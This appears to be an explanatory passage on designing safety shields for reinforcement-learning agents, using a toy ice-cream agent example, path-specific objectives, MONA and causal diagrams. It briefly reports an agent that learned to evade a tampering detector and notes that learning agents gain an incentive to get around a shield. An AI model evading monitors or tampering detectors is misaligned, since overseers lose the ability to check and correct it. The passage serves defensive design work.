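Suppose the ice-cream agent meets the cyclist. With a discount factor of 0.9, going the long way at once scores 1. Waiting a step for the cyclist scores 0.9, and so does pushing the person on the short path before going the long way. The shield rejects going at once because of the cyclist. If it then accepted an act with the next-highest score without testing it, the agent might push the person into the river. If it tests that act too, it rejects the push, and the agent waits and loses a tenth of its reward.

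When the concern is users' opinions, the designer would rely on the path-specific objective and on trials with real users, because the shield has no definition of harm to apply. For a language-model agent whose designers can't list the routes, MONA could replace the path-specific objective, and a shield could check each step for the single-step harms that MONA misses.

A shield can create a new incentive if the agent keeps learning while the shield is in place. The agent loses reward when the shield rejects an act, so the diagram gains a path from the agent's decision through what the shield observes to the reward. Uesato and colleagues' agent, for example, learned to evade a tampering detector. The designer should therefore treat the shield's observations and logs as delicate too, or add the shield only after training. Sahbane and colleagues' shield didn't have this problem because it checked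 every situation exactly, so the agent could not evade it.

Cano Córdoba designs shields that remain safe when observations arrive late, and tests them in a driving simulator. His method for reviewing accidents generates counterfactual versions of the recorded run to measure how much control the agent had and how far it seemed to act intentionally. In a combined design, such a review could help show which part had failed. If the harm was a side effect, the shield's limit or its predictions need correcting. If the agent seems to have caused the harm on purpose, the designer should look for a missing arrow in the diagram, or for a goal that the agent learned despite its objective.
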